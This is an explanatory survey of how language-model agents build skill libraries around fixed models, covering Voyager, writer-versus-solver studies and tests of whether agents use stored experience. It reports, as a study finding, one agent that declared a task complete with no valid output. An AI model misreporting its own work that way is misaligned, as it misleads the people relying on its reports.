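# Plateaus and ceilings in open-ended language-model agent learning

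## How an agent accumulates skills around a fixed model

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Ordinarily it starts every job afresh, but some agents set themselves tasks and save the procedures that worked for later use, while the weights of the underlying model never change. Researchers call such a model fixed, or frozen. Everything editable around it (prompts, memory, tools, control code, stored procedures) is the harness. Each stored procedure, in code or in plain language, is a skill, and the whole store is the skill library. This design is attractive because progress should compound, with each solved task adding skills that make the next one easier. In practice, progress often slows, sometimes stops, and occasionally turns into decline.

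### The Voyager loop

The pattern comes from Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that Wang, Xie and colleagues presented in *VOYAGER* (2023). Minecraft has no set goal. Players explore a landscape newly generated for each world, gather materials and make tools. Better tools let them collect better materials, starting with wood and moving on to stone, iron and diamond.

Voyager starts each turn of its loop by having OpenAI's GPT-4 choose a task, a step Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 receives the Minecraft character's position, health and inventory, a list of nearby blocks, and a record of the tasks completed and failed so far. Its instructions are to discover as many diverse things as possible without picking anything too hard for now, and it answers with a single task, such as mining three logs. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task using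 Mineflayer, a library that controls Minecraft characters. When the program runs, the game returns messages about what went wrong, such as needing two more planks to make sticks, and the code interpreter returns errors. In one case GPT-4 had tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The error message went into the next prompt, and the next version of the program made a wooden axe.

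A separate GPT-4 call, the critic, then checks the character's state to decide whether the task succeeded. If not, it suggests what to do. After four failed rounds of code writing, the agent drops the task and gets another from the curriculum, though it may return to the first one later.

When a program passes, the system adds it to the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan. The system embeds the plan together with feedback from the game and adds the five nearest skills to GPT-4's prompt. New programs can call old ones. In 309 test lookups, done while the library was still young, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the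 time.

The idea has since spread from Minecraft to coding and robotics. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces the Agent Skills format back to Voyager. In this format, which coding agents such as Claude Code now read, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, describes a robotics example in which a team of agents proposes its own practice tasks and distils the successful functions into a library for other agents.

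### What changes and what stays

A compact notation helps to keep track of where a gain comes from. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write the agent at step t as a pair,

A_t = (f, H_t),

where f is the model, which stays fixed, and H_t is the harness, which changes. After a batch of tasks an update procedure e reads the old harness and the evidence D_t from the attempts, and proposes an edit:

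ΔH_t = e(H_{t−1}, D_t), and H_t = Apply(H_{t−1}, ΔH_t).

In Voyager, the fixed model f is GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 used for secondary tasks. The harness consists of the prompts, the Mineflayer functions, the control code, the skill library and the record of past tasks. Only the library and the record grow, and the rest stays as Wang and colleagues wrote it.

The pair does not include the state of the world. An iron pickaxe lets a Minecraft character collect items it otherwise could not, whether or not the agent has learned anything, and in Voyager's runs the character kept its inventory even after dying. A rising item count therefore reflects both the contents of H_t and the character's inventory.

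### The 2023 experiment

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each, and it obtained 63, 58 and 67 distinct items. For comparison, they adapted three general agent designs from text tasks to Minecraft: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action; Reflexion, which adds written reflection on failures; and AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into smaller ones. ReAct and Reflexion finished with two to five items, and AutoGPT with 11 to 25. Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 iterations on average and AutoGPT after 92 (with a spread of 72 over three runs), which is the basis for the paper's figure of 15.3 times faster. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

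These baselines had no curriculum and no library, and AutoGPT had no critic either, so Voyager's lead over them does not show how much the library helped. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with ablations, removing or replacing one part at a time. Without its library, Voyager reached wood, stone and iron tools after 7, 9 and 29 iterations, compared with 6, 11 and 21 for the full system, and it never reached diamond. The version without a library tended to plateau in the later stages of the run, while the full system kept finding items.

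Other parts of Voyager had a larger effect on the total item count. When Wang and colleagues replaced the automatic curriculum with a random choice from 101 items that Voyager was known to obtain, the count fell by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent had the means to do them. A hand-written sequence of steps towards a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum. Removing the critic reduced the count by 73%, probably in part because the agent then spent four rounds of code writing on every task, including those it had already solved at the first try. The count was 5.7 times as high when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 still chose the tasks and checked the results in both cases, so this test measures the effect of a weaker coder, not of a weaker model throughout.

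Swapping the model is an imperfect test of its effect. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) put the newer GPT-4o into Voyager's loop with as few other changes as possible. With GPT-4o, the agent needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 for the original. It made an iron pickaxe in only two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4. If so, the effects of f and H are hard to separate, and a new model can look worse because the harness was written for an old one.

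These tests cannot show whether the full Voyager eventually levels off, because every run stopped at 160 iterations. A curve that flattens at iteration 400 may look the same up to iteration 160 as one that keeps climbing forever. Removing the library made the plateau come earlier, but this does not mean that keeping it prevents a plateau permanently. Each version was also run only three times, and the diamond result rests on a single success.

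*Project Sid* (2024), a simulation of many Minecraft agents at once, suggests that item discovery may plateau in runs longer than Voyager's. When 49 agents explored for four hours, the number of different items they had collected between them levelled off at about 320 in repeated runs, a third of all the items in the game. The system used a different architecture from Voyager's, and the paper calls a direct comparison difficult.

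### Did the library carry anything over?

For a fairer test of the library, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four new tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average. ReAct, Reflexion and plain AutoGPT completed none within the limit of 50. Without its library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, in 26 to 36 iterations. This suggests that the library made the agent faster but only slightly expanded what it could do. AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts when given Voyager's library, so the stored programs were of some use to a different agent.

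Some of the apparent discovery was also recall. *Lomekwi* (2026) splits the chance of finding something into three factors: coming across it, recognising what it is good for, and carrying out the action. To obtain rotten flesh in Minecraft, a player has to meet a zombie, realise that zombies drop it, and kill one. GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft, so recognition was close to certain from the start, whereas a human newcomer has to find out what zombies drop.

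The new-world test also lacked a control for unrelated experience. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four conditions in a reset Minecraft world: no earlier experience, related experience, unrelated experience, and related experience in shuffled order, all with the same number of steps. The agent carries over only what it has saved. Related experience brought no stable gain. It helped on neither of the two tool-making tests, and a small gain in crafting with new kinds of wood depended on one of five random seeds. The study did not test Voyager, and many of its agents failed so early, at collecting wood or at basic crafting, that their later abilities could not be measured. This makes the negative result weak, but a claim of transfer needs this kind of comparison.

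### Open-ended learning, plateaus and ceilings

Voyager's authors called it open-ended. In the loose sense, open-ended learning has no fixed final task and is meant to keep producing new abilities. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise by bringing in an observer. The system turns out a series of artifacts (for an agent, these could be programs or abilities), and the observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error on artifact T after seeing the first t. The series is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with

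E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that an observer who stopped learning at time t would always meet something harder to predict further on. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that watching for longer always helps. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. A television showing static fails, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise nothing new is left. A television that jumps between arbitrary channels fails as well, since the past channels are no guide to the next. An agent that files its hundredth variant of a wood-chopping script is much like the static.

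Both conditions cover all future time, so no experiment can check them, and Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, whose novelty began to plateau after about a month of training. They attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network. They also argue that a language model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for anyone who can model that data, except that new material in its context might let it recombine ideas without end if something outside the model checks the results. An agent with a skill library relies on this possibility. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-evolving agents and models with memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended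 ones, which seems accurate.

A plateau is a stretch of a run in which further experience brings little or no measured gain. A ceiling is a level that a system cannot pass however long it runs, unless someone changes part of it. A chart can show a plateau but not a ceiling, because a ceiling depends on what would happen in runs nobody has made. The closest one can get to evidence for a ceiling is to extend the run and, in a separate test, change one part of the system.

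Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, did both in Minecraft. In Voyager and many later systems, the tool for mining a block searches all the map data loaded around the character, so it can walk straight to buried ore that the agent has never seen. Yi and colleagues rebuilt the tools to use only what the agent had seen or touched. Three mid-sized models from 2026 then reached their first diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, compared with 76% to 94% with the older kind of tool. Doubling one model's playing time did not raise its score to the level the older tools gave in the normal time. A larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of runs but stalled just beyond that point. These results don't prove that there is a ceiling, because even more time might have helped and the stronger model did get further. But scores barely changed with extra time and rose sharply when the tools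 changed, which is what a ceiling would produce. The result also suggests that some of Voyager's discoveries came from its hand-written tools.

### Measures

Item counts suit Minecraft. Many later studies use tasks that an attempt either solves or fails, and report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, or pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each task one makes n attempts, with n at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

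pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. The average over tasks is the score. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues showed that it comes out too low consistently.

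The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. A learning agent breaks this assumption once it carries a lesson from one attempt into the next, so pass@k makes most sense for a model with a fixed harness. It is still a useful reference point for a learning agent. If the agent's pass@1 rises over a long run towards the pass@k that the bare model had at the start, the agent has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

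Held-out tasks, which the experimenter uses only for measurement, keep an agent from earning credit for looking up an answer it has saved. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let their agent learn from 60 programming problems and scored it on 40 others in each round. Lin and colleagues got the same protection with a single stream of tasks by scoring each task with the harness as it stood before the agent learned anything from that task.

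### Four reasons for a flat curve

If the measurement is sound, a flat learning curve may mean that the agent is close to the maximum score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Lin and colleagues found that an updated harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 2.6 percentage points and the weaker Qwen3-235B's by 19.3. They think the stronger model had little room left to improve. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues began with 378 programming problems, removed about 273 that their model solved in all five trial runs, and drew the 100 they used from the rest. When scores are near the maximum, the remedy is a harder test, since the skill library may be working well.

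An agent may also stop improving because it has run out of new tasks. Hughes and colleagues expect this to happen with POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, once the agents can handle every terrain the generator can produce. Skill libraries show a milder form of the problem. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), the share of proposed skills that passed the checks fell from round to round as the library came to cover the most common failures. The library never came near its limit of 50 skills, so lack of space did not cause the decline. Such an agent needs new tasks, because more time on the old ones will do little.

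A third possibility is that the model cannot use more help. Qwen3-32B, a weak model, had a lot of room to improve but gained only 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Lin and colleagues found that it loaded its skills about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did load them, it drifted from the instructions much faster over a long task. Writing better skills for such a model is largely wasted effort, and Lin and colleagues recommend training models to invoke the harness and keep following it.

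Finally, the library may have begun to do harm. Zhang and colleagues define library drift as the point where an agent's expected pass@1 with its skills falls below its pass@1 with none. Their own system, which retires skills with a poor record and keeps at most 50, rose from 0.258 to 0.584 on the held-out problems over 100 rounds. When they let it retire skills after 20 trials instead of 100, it removed nearly all of them, ended with two active skills and lost 0.019, or less than one problem in 40. Too much pruning caused that loss. Their tests did not show the harm from an overgrown library that the theory describes. Doubling the limit to 100 skills left the average gain about the same, though results varied far more between runs. Library drift is therefore possible, but these tests are weak evidence for how often it happens. An easy check is to run the same tasks again with the library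 switched off. If the score goes up, the library needs upkeep before it needs more skills.

The model is the most likely cause of Voyager's one reported plateau, which occurred in the runs without a skill library. There was no library to do harm, Minecraft had hundreds of items left to find, and the curriculum could still propose tasks, although it sometimes asked for impossible ones, such as a copper sword. With no earlier programs to call, GPT-4 had to write each long procedure from scratch, and beyond a certain length it may have been unable to do so in four tries. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they credit the library with making more complex actions possible, but three runs of 160 iterations are too few to confirm it.

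## What the fixed model limits

Without a skill library, Voyager probably stalled because it was limited to what GPT-4 could write from scratch in four tries. With a library, an agent's model has to write a skill after one task, recognise that the skill applies to a later task, and then carry it out, sometimes over dozens of steps. One fixed model usually does all three jobs, so when a library stops improving results, it is hard to tell which job is limiting the agent. The answer affects the cost of a fix, because a model that only writes skills runs between tasks and is fairly cheap to upgrade, whereas the model that attempts the tasks runs at every step.

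Voyager's search step automatically put stored programs into GPT-4's prompt, and when GPT-4 called one, the computer ran it. Many newer agents store skills as written instructions instead. This leaves more work to the model, which may have to request a skill before it can read it and then has to turn each instruction into an action.

### Separating the writer from the solver

Lin and colleagues measured these jobs separately by letting one model write the skills while another attempted the tasks. Call them the writer, e, and the solver, f. Let J(f, H) be the share of tasks that f solves with harness H, and let H_T be the harness after T rounds of edits. The gain for the pair is

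Δ(f, e) = J(f, H_T) − J(f, H_0).

Two summary measures follow:

Δ_update(e) = the mean of Δ(f, e) over three fixed solvers,

Δ_benefit(f) = the largest Δ(f, e) over three fixed writers.

The updating gain measures a model's performance as a writer, and the benefit gain measures its performance as a solver. Lin and colleagues scored each task before the agent learned from it, so the early tasks, when the agent had few skills to use, probably lower the measured gains.

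The study used seven models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the open models Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. The number before the B in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, served only as a writer. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software issues from GitHub, MCP-Atlas, which has 500 requests that each take three to six tool calls, and SkillsBench, which has 86 tasks from 11 fields. SkillsBench comes with human-written skills, but the agents started without them.

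Changing the writer made little difference. The average gain with the best writer was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with the worst on SWE-bench Verified, 3.0 on MCP-Atlas and 3.1 on SkillsBench. Qwen3-235B was the best writer on SWE-bench Verified but the worst on MCP-Atlas, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the best on SkillsBench. The choice of solver mattered far more. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 solved 61% of tasks without learned skills, while Qwen3-235B solved 25%. Even when Opus was paired with its worst writer and Qwen3-235B with its best, Opus stayed 18.6 to 35.2 points ahead, depending on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend their money on the solver.

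On one SkillsBench task, a skill written by a small model helped the agent as much as one written by a larger model. The task was to process a log of computing jobs. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 did not filter for the events that mark a job as finished, and it scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill for the task, and both skills listed the same five steps, including the missing filter. With either skill, Opus scored 1.0.

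The conclusion about solvers is sound advice for getting a high score, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why learning slows, because it compares a 3-point difference in growth with a 36-point difference in starting level. On MCP-Atlas, the best writer produced an average gain of 3.6 points and the worst 0.6, a sixfold difference in what the agents learned. Some of the difference between writers may be noise, since the 3.1-point spread on SkillsBench amounts to about eight tasks out of 258 and the writers' ranking changed between benchmarks. There is no sign in the results that bigger models write better skills, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

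A writer also works from the solver's attempts. In the log-processing example, Qwen3.5-9B was reading what Opus had done, so part of the quality of its skill may have come from Opus. An experiment in *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed skills on separate training tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of GitHub issues, and these skills raised the stronger Opus 4.7's score on new tasks from 68.8% to 73.4%. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) relies on the same kind of transfer, building a single skill memory from one mid-sized model's failures for other models to reuse. That memory covers what a mid-sized model gets wrong, which may not be what a stronger one needs.

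How the writer works may matter more than which model it is. Many systems ask the writer for an edit in a single call, so it has to guess from text why an attempt failed. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the writer is an agent that can run commands. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it wrote a script that recalculated the solver's workbook and compared it with the expected one cell by cell. This let it check its explanation of a failure before putting it into a skill. With the resulting skills, the solver passed more held-out episodes than it did with two other methods on both benchmarks tested. But the system differs from those methods in four design choices, so the gain cannot be attributed solely to making the writer an agent.

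Weak writing does look like the problem in the board game Settlers of Catan. In 2025, researchers had language models play the game and rewrite their own strategy prompts between matches. Compared with a plain agent on the same model, Claude 3.7's average rose from 3.7 to 7.2 victory points (ten are needed to win), GPT-4o's from 3.6 to 4.4, and Mistral Large's from 3.6 to 3.7. Claude wrote detailed plans for where to settle and what to build. Mistral mostly reacted to the last result and made superficial changes to its prompt, which can't help any player much. Since each model both wrote and played, the results don't separate the effects of the two jobs, and a few games of Catan are a noisy measure.

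### Loading a skill and following it

The solvers' results are less consistent than the writers'. The table gives each model's starting pass rate and its benefit gain in points, with the gain as a share of the model's initial failures in brackets.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 + 4.4 (5%) | 3.6 + 1.0 (1%) | 0.0 + 5.8 (6%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 + 19.3 (24%) | 25.0 + 4.3 (6%) | 4.7 + 1.1 (1%) |
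| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 + 15.8 (21%) | 28.0 + 7.0 (10%) | 0.0 + 7.0 (7%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 + 2.4 (7%) | 42.4 + 3.6 (6%) | 5.8 + 15.1 (16%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 + 2.8 (10%) | 54.0 + 3.2 (7%) | 24.4 + 3.5 (5%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 + 2.6 (10%) | 61.0 + 3.6 (9%) | 25.6 + 5.8 (8%) |

Lin and colleagues interpret their results as a hump, in which weak models gain little, mid-strength models gain the most, and strong models gain less. The hump is clear on SWE-bench Verified and fainter elsewhere. The smallest gains may be noise, because the benefit gain uses the best result from three writers, and the best of three noisy results tends to show a gain even without real improvement. Haiku 4.5 gains 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, yet two of the three writers lowered its score. Opus's gain there is small but more consistent, since all seven writers raised its score.

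At the weak end, Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but seldom loaded a skill. In one SkillsBench attempt, for example, it correctly identified the skill it needed but put the request in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepted only one kind of action per message, so it rejected the whole message, and the model continued without the skill. A more forgiving parser would have prevented this failure, so some apparent limits of the model are actually limits of the setup around it.

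Models don't always follow a skill that has been loaded into the prompt. To measure how often they do, Lin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each loaded skill into a checklist and judge the attempts against it, without being told which model had made them. Opus 4.6 followed its loaded skills in 76% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as reliably as Opus did but followed them only 35% of the time. In one task, the skill told the agent to try one text-to-speech method and then others if it failed. Qwen3-32B hit a missing file on the first method, never tried the others, and eventually declared the task complete with no valid output.

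The judge's scores also show how steeply solvers drift during a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B scored 0.52 just after loading a skill, 0.22 halfway through and 0.13 at the end, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80. A longer skill or task therefore disadvantages a weak solver more, even when every instruction is correct.

The best evidence that the solver is the bottleneck comes from Wei and colleagues, whose system selects skills and puts them straight into the prompt, so the solver does not have to request them. On SWE-bench Lite, Opus 4.7 rose from 70.7% to 75.3% with skills it wrote itself and to 76.0% with skills written by Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 58.0% to 55.3% with its own skills and to 55.7% with those written by Opus. In these tests, whether the skills helped depended on which model used them rather than which model wrote them. Sonnet's drops are only seven or eight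 tasks out of 300, so it is safer to conclude that it gained nothing than that the skills harmed it.

The benefit of memory over time can also differ between models. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) tests agents on time-series analysis over successive periods, comparing those that carry memory forward with those that start each period fresh. Memory helped the larger model, Qwen-3.5-397B. It also helped Gemma-4-31B early on, but the advantage then narrowed and finally reversed. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Still, a plateau in one model's run is weak evidence that another model would have levelled off on the same stream of tasks.

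### Has the strongest model run out of room?

Lin and colleagues attribute Opus 4.6's small gain on SWE-bench Verified to a nearly exhausted benchmark, but their own numbers support that only in part. On SkillsBench, Opus failed three quarters of the tasks at the start and still gained just 5.8 points. As a share of its initial failures, its gains are 10%, 9% and 8% on the three benchmarks, which is remarkably even given how different the starting scores are. Lack of room helps explain why Opus gained less on SWE-bench Verified than on SkillsBench. It does not explain why the skills removed only about a tenth of the failures each time. (The tasks a strong model still fails are presumably the hardest ones, so a tenth of them may be worth more than a tenth of a weak model's failures.)

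That tenth is not necessarily the most that Opus 4.6 can get out of a skill library. Wei and colleagues tested the same model with another learning method on five benchmarks. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its score rose from 62.9% to 73.0%. It solved nine more tasks, which cut its failures by more than a quarter. Several earlier methods failed to improve the score with the same model and tasks. One that stores workflows from past tasks left it at 62.9%, and one that keeps a running cheat sheet lowered it to 60.7%. Someone who had tried only those two methods might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was at its ceiling.

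Room to improve did not predict the gains well either. On CL-Bench, which tests whether models can learn from new material in their prompt, Opus started at 29.5% and gained 4.5 points. On τ-bench, which tests customer service, it started at 72.7% and gained 4.2 points. Similarity between tasks seems to matter more. Within CL-Bench, scores rose 9.8 points on tasks that involve carrying out a procedure and fell 2.5 points on tasks that involve discovering something from data or simulation. Stored procedures help when the next task calls for much the same procedure, but they may be too specific for exploratory work.

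The CL-Bench results also cast doubt on the hump. No model solved more than 31% of those tasks before learning, so all had plenty of room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, while the weaker Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS gained 1.1 and 0.8. Stronger models therefore seem to get more out of a library when the test is hard enough. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that strong models have no use for skills, and no evidence that they have reached a ceiling.

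### Do agents use what they store?

A gain after adding skills is evidence, but not proof, that the agent learned from them, because text can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use the content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents used their stored experience by damaging it and checking whether performance changed. If it didn't, the agent was probably not relying on the content.

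Zhao and colleagues worked with four existing agent designs, 13 models and nine benchmarks, and they distinguished two kinds of experience. Raw experience is the full record of what the agent saw and did in an earlier attempt. Condensed experience is a summary or general lesson drawn from these records. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed experience, garbled its key details, or replaced it with irrelevant generic advice or meaningless symbols.

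Damaging the raw records usually hurt performance a great deal, while damaging the condensed notes mostly made little difference. The notes might have had nothing to add to the full records, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only condensed notes. Removing the notes lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of website tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even with symbols, hardly lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. The agent seems to have benefited from having a block of text in that place, regardless of its content.

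This is a problem for the whole field because studies usually compare an agent with skills to one without them, which can't distinguish the effect of useful content from a placebo effect. The judge's checklist in the study by Lin and colleagues can't distinguish them either, because an agent might have completed every step without the skills. Running the agent with scrambled skills takes few resources and would directly test whether the content matters.

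Larger models had the same problem. Across six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, performance rose with size, but damaging the notes still had little effect. Each model had written its own notes, so the larger models should have had better ones. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output in a text-based household game. The notes had little influence in any layer. In the later layers, the steps of the current attempt had by far the most influence, which fits how weak models drift from their instructions as a task goes on.

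Sometimes the notes made the agent worse. Zhao and colleagues looked at website tasks that an agent solved without notes and failed with them. In 62% to 79% of these failures, Qwen3-32B was distracted and pursued the goal implied by the notes instead of the one the user had given it. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often jumped to conclusions, for instance by assuming that an item had to be on the page because the notes suggested it. In other tasks, experience made little difference. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B got 62 out of 100 right with its experience intact and 63 to 65 with it damaged in various ways, presumably because it already knew most of the relevant facts.

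It is unclear how far this carries over to skill libraries, because a skill often falls somewhere between a full record and a general lesson. The log-processing skill named the specific filter that Opus had left out, whereas a note advising the agent to check its filters carefully might well have done nothing. This suggests that skills should be concrete. Zhao and colleagues recommend much the same, and also recommend supplying experience only when the agent needs it. Voyager's skills are programs that the computer runs, so they are about as concrete as a skill can be.

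### What a new tool adds

In the study by Lin and colleagues, the writers could edit skills and, on MCP-Atlas, prompts and memories, but not tools. The study therefore leaves out learning through tools, which the fixed model may restrict least, as *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows with an agent that writes its own tools.

Their agent splits a task into parts and searches its store for a suitable tool for each part. If it finds none, the model writes one, using web search results and notes from earlier tool-building. After the task, the model drafts tests for the new tool and revises the tool until it passes. The tool goes into the store only after passing. The system can also create expert agents, which are role descriptions with a set of tools attached. The underlying model, GPT-5-chat, stays fixed throughout.

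Every agent in the comparison used that model and started with web search as its only tool. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that often require opening files or other media, the model scored 18.5% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The best of four methods that learn only from experience reached 19.8%, while Mem2Evolve reached 76.3%. Most of Mem2Evolve's gain came from tools rather than from combining them with experience, because Alita, an earlier system that builds tools without drawing on past experience, already scored 72.7%. Alita's score is 67.6% if GAIA's three difficulty levels are averaged, as Cheng and colleagues did for Mem2Evolve.

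A written skill can only change which of the available actions the model chooses. If none of those actions can read a spreadsheet or extract the sound from a video, even perfect advice on those tasks won't help. A tool adds an action, and it can also take over work that the model does unreliably. If the model gets each step of a 50-step procedure right 98% of the time, independently, it will complete the procedure in about 36% of attempts (0.98^50). Advice that raises the accuracy of each step to 99% increases this to about 61%. A program that performs all 50 steps needs only one correct call, and testing may catch any bug before the agent relies on the program.

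The same is true of planning in games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model translates the rules of a game into a program, and a conventional planning algorithm uses the program to list the legal moves and search ahead. The algorithm chooses the moves, so the model doesn't have to think many moves ahead, which it may do poorly. In Catan, a related system that had a language model write and refine a complete player program won 54% of games against the strongest hand-written bot, while the prompt-rewriting agents won at most one game in ten.

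A fixed model does not put a fixed limit on what the agent around it can do, but it does limit which tools the agent can build. On GAIA, 33% of Mem2Evolve's new tools passed their tests on the first attempt when the model had no notes from earlier tool-building, compared with 51% when it had them. Past experience helped here, perhaps because it was used to write code that either ran or failed. The model also has to identify missing tools and write tests that catch its mistakes.

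The 58 points also partly reflect how little the agents had at the start. An agent that begins with only web search gains a great deal from its first file reader, which a human engineer could have supplied in advance. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.4% on GAIA using only ready-made tools. Later tools are unlikely to add as much as the first few. Switching off tool creation lowered Mem2Evolve's average across all eight benchmarks from 70.2% to 60.0%, close to the 58.4% of the best experience-only method.

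New tools hardly mattered on some tasks. Mem2Evolve and the experience-only method both scored 60.8% on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several articles, and scored 94.3% and 93.4% respectively in the household game. The actions available in the game were already sufficient. On HotpotQA, web search could find the articles, but the agent still relied on GPT-5-chat to understand them.

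## Turning past solutions into reusable skills

A stored skill helps an agent only if it applies to tasks other than the one it came from. After solving a problem, an agent has a record of everything it did, including failed commands and details specific to that task. To turn this record into a skill, the model has to work out which parts are worth repeating and when. An agent that does this badly can keep adding skills without getting better at new tasks.

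### From a record to a procedure

Suppose a user asks an agent to total a shop's orders for the year. The shop's server returns orders in numbered pages of 25, and there are 83 orders, so the agent fetches pages 1 to 4 and adds them up. If it saves "fetch pages 1 to 4 of the orders and add them up", the skill is too narrow. Once the shop has more than 100 orders, it will give a wrong total without an error message. If the agent saves "make sure to retrieve all the data", the skill is too vague, because it doesn't explain how. A more useful version would be: "When a server returns results in numbered pages and the task needs all of them, request pages in order until one comes back empty. Then compare the number of records with the server's total, if it gives one."

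This version keeps the sequence of steps, the rule for stopping and a check on the result. It drops the shop, the number of pages and the agent's failed attempts. It also states when to use the skill, which matters because some servers don't number their pages. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 30 groups of tasks built around skills like this one, with descriptions of when to use each skill.

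*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) required contributors to write each skill for a whole class of tasks and to leave out the test task's file names and constants, its expected outputs, and any exact sequence of commands that would solve it. An agent with only one success, like the one in the shop example that never saw a fifth page, would find these rules hard to follow because it can't tell from one record which details will change next time.

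### Skills written by people and by models

Li and colleagues gave agents the same 84 tasks with and without human-written skills. Across seven combinations of model and agent program, the skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. Five of the combinations were also tested with skills that the models wrote themselves, which lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points. Human-written skills raised it by 16.5 points in the same five combinations.

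A later version of *SkillsBench* (2026) has 87 tasks and newer models. Human-written skills added 16.6 points on average across 18 combinations. Three of these combinations also ran with self-written skills. The table gives pass rates in percent for every model that ran under all three conditions.

| Model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier version* | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
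| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| *Later version* | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |

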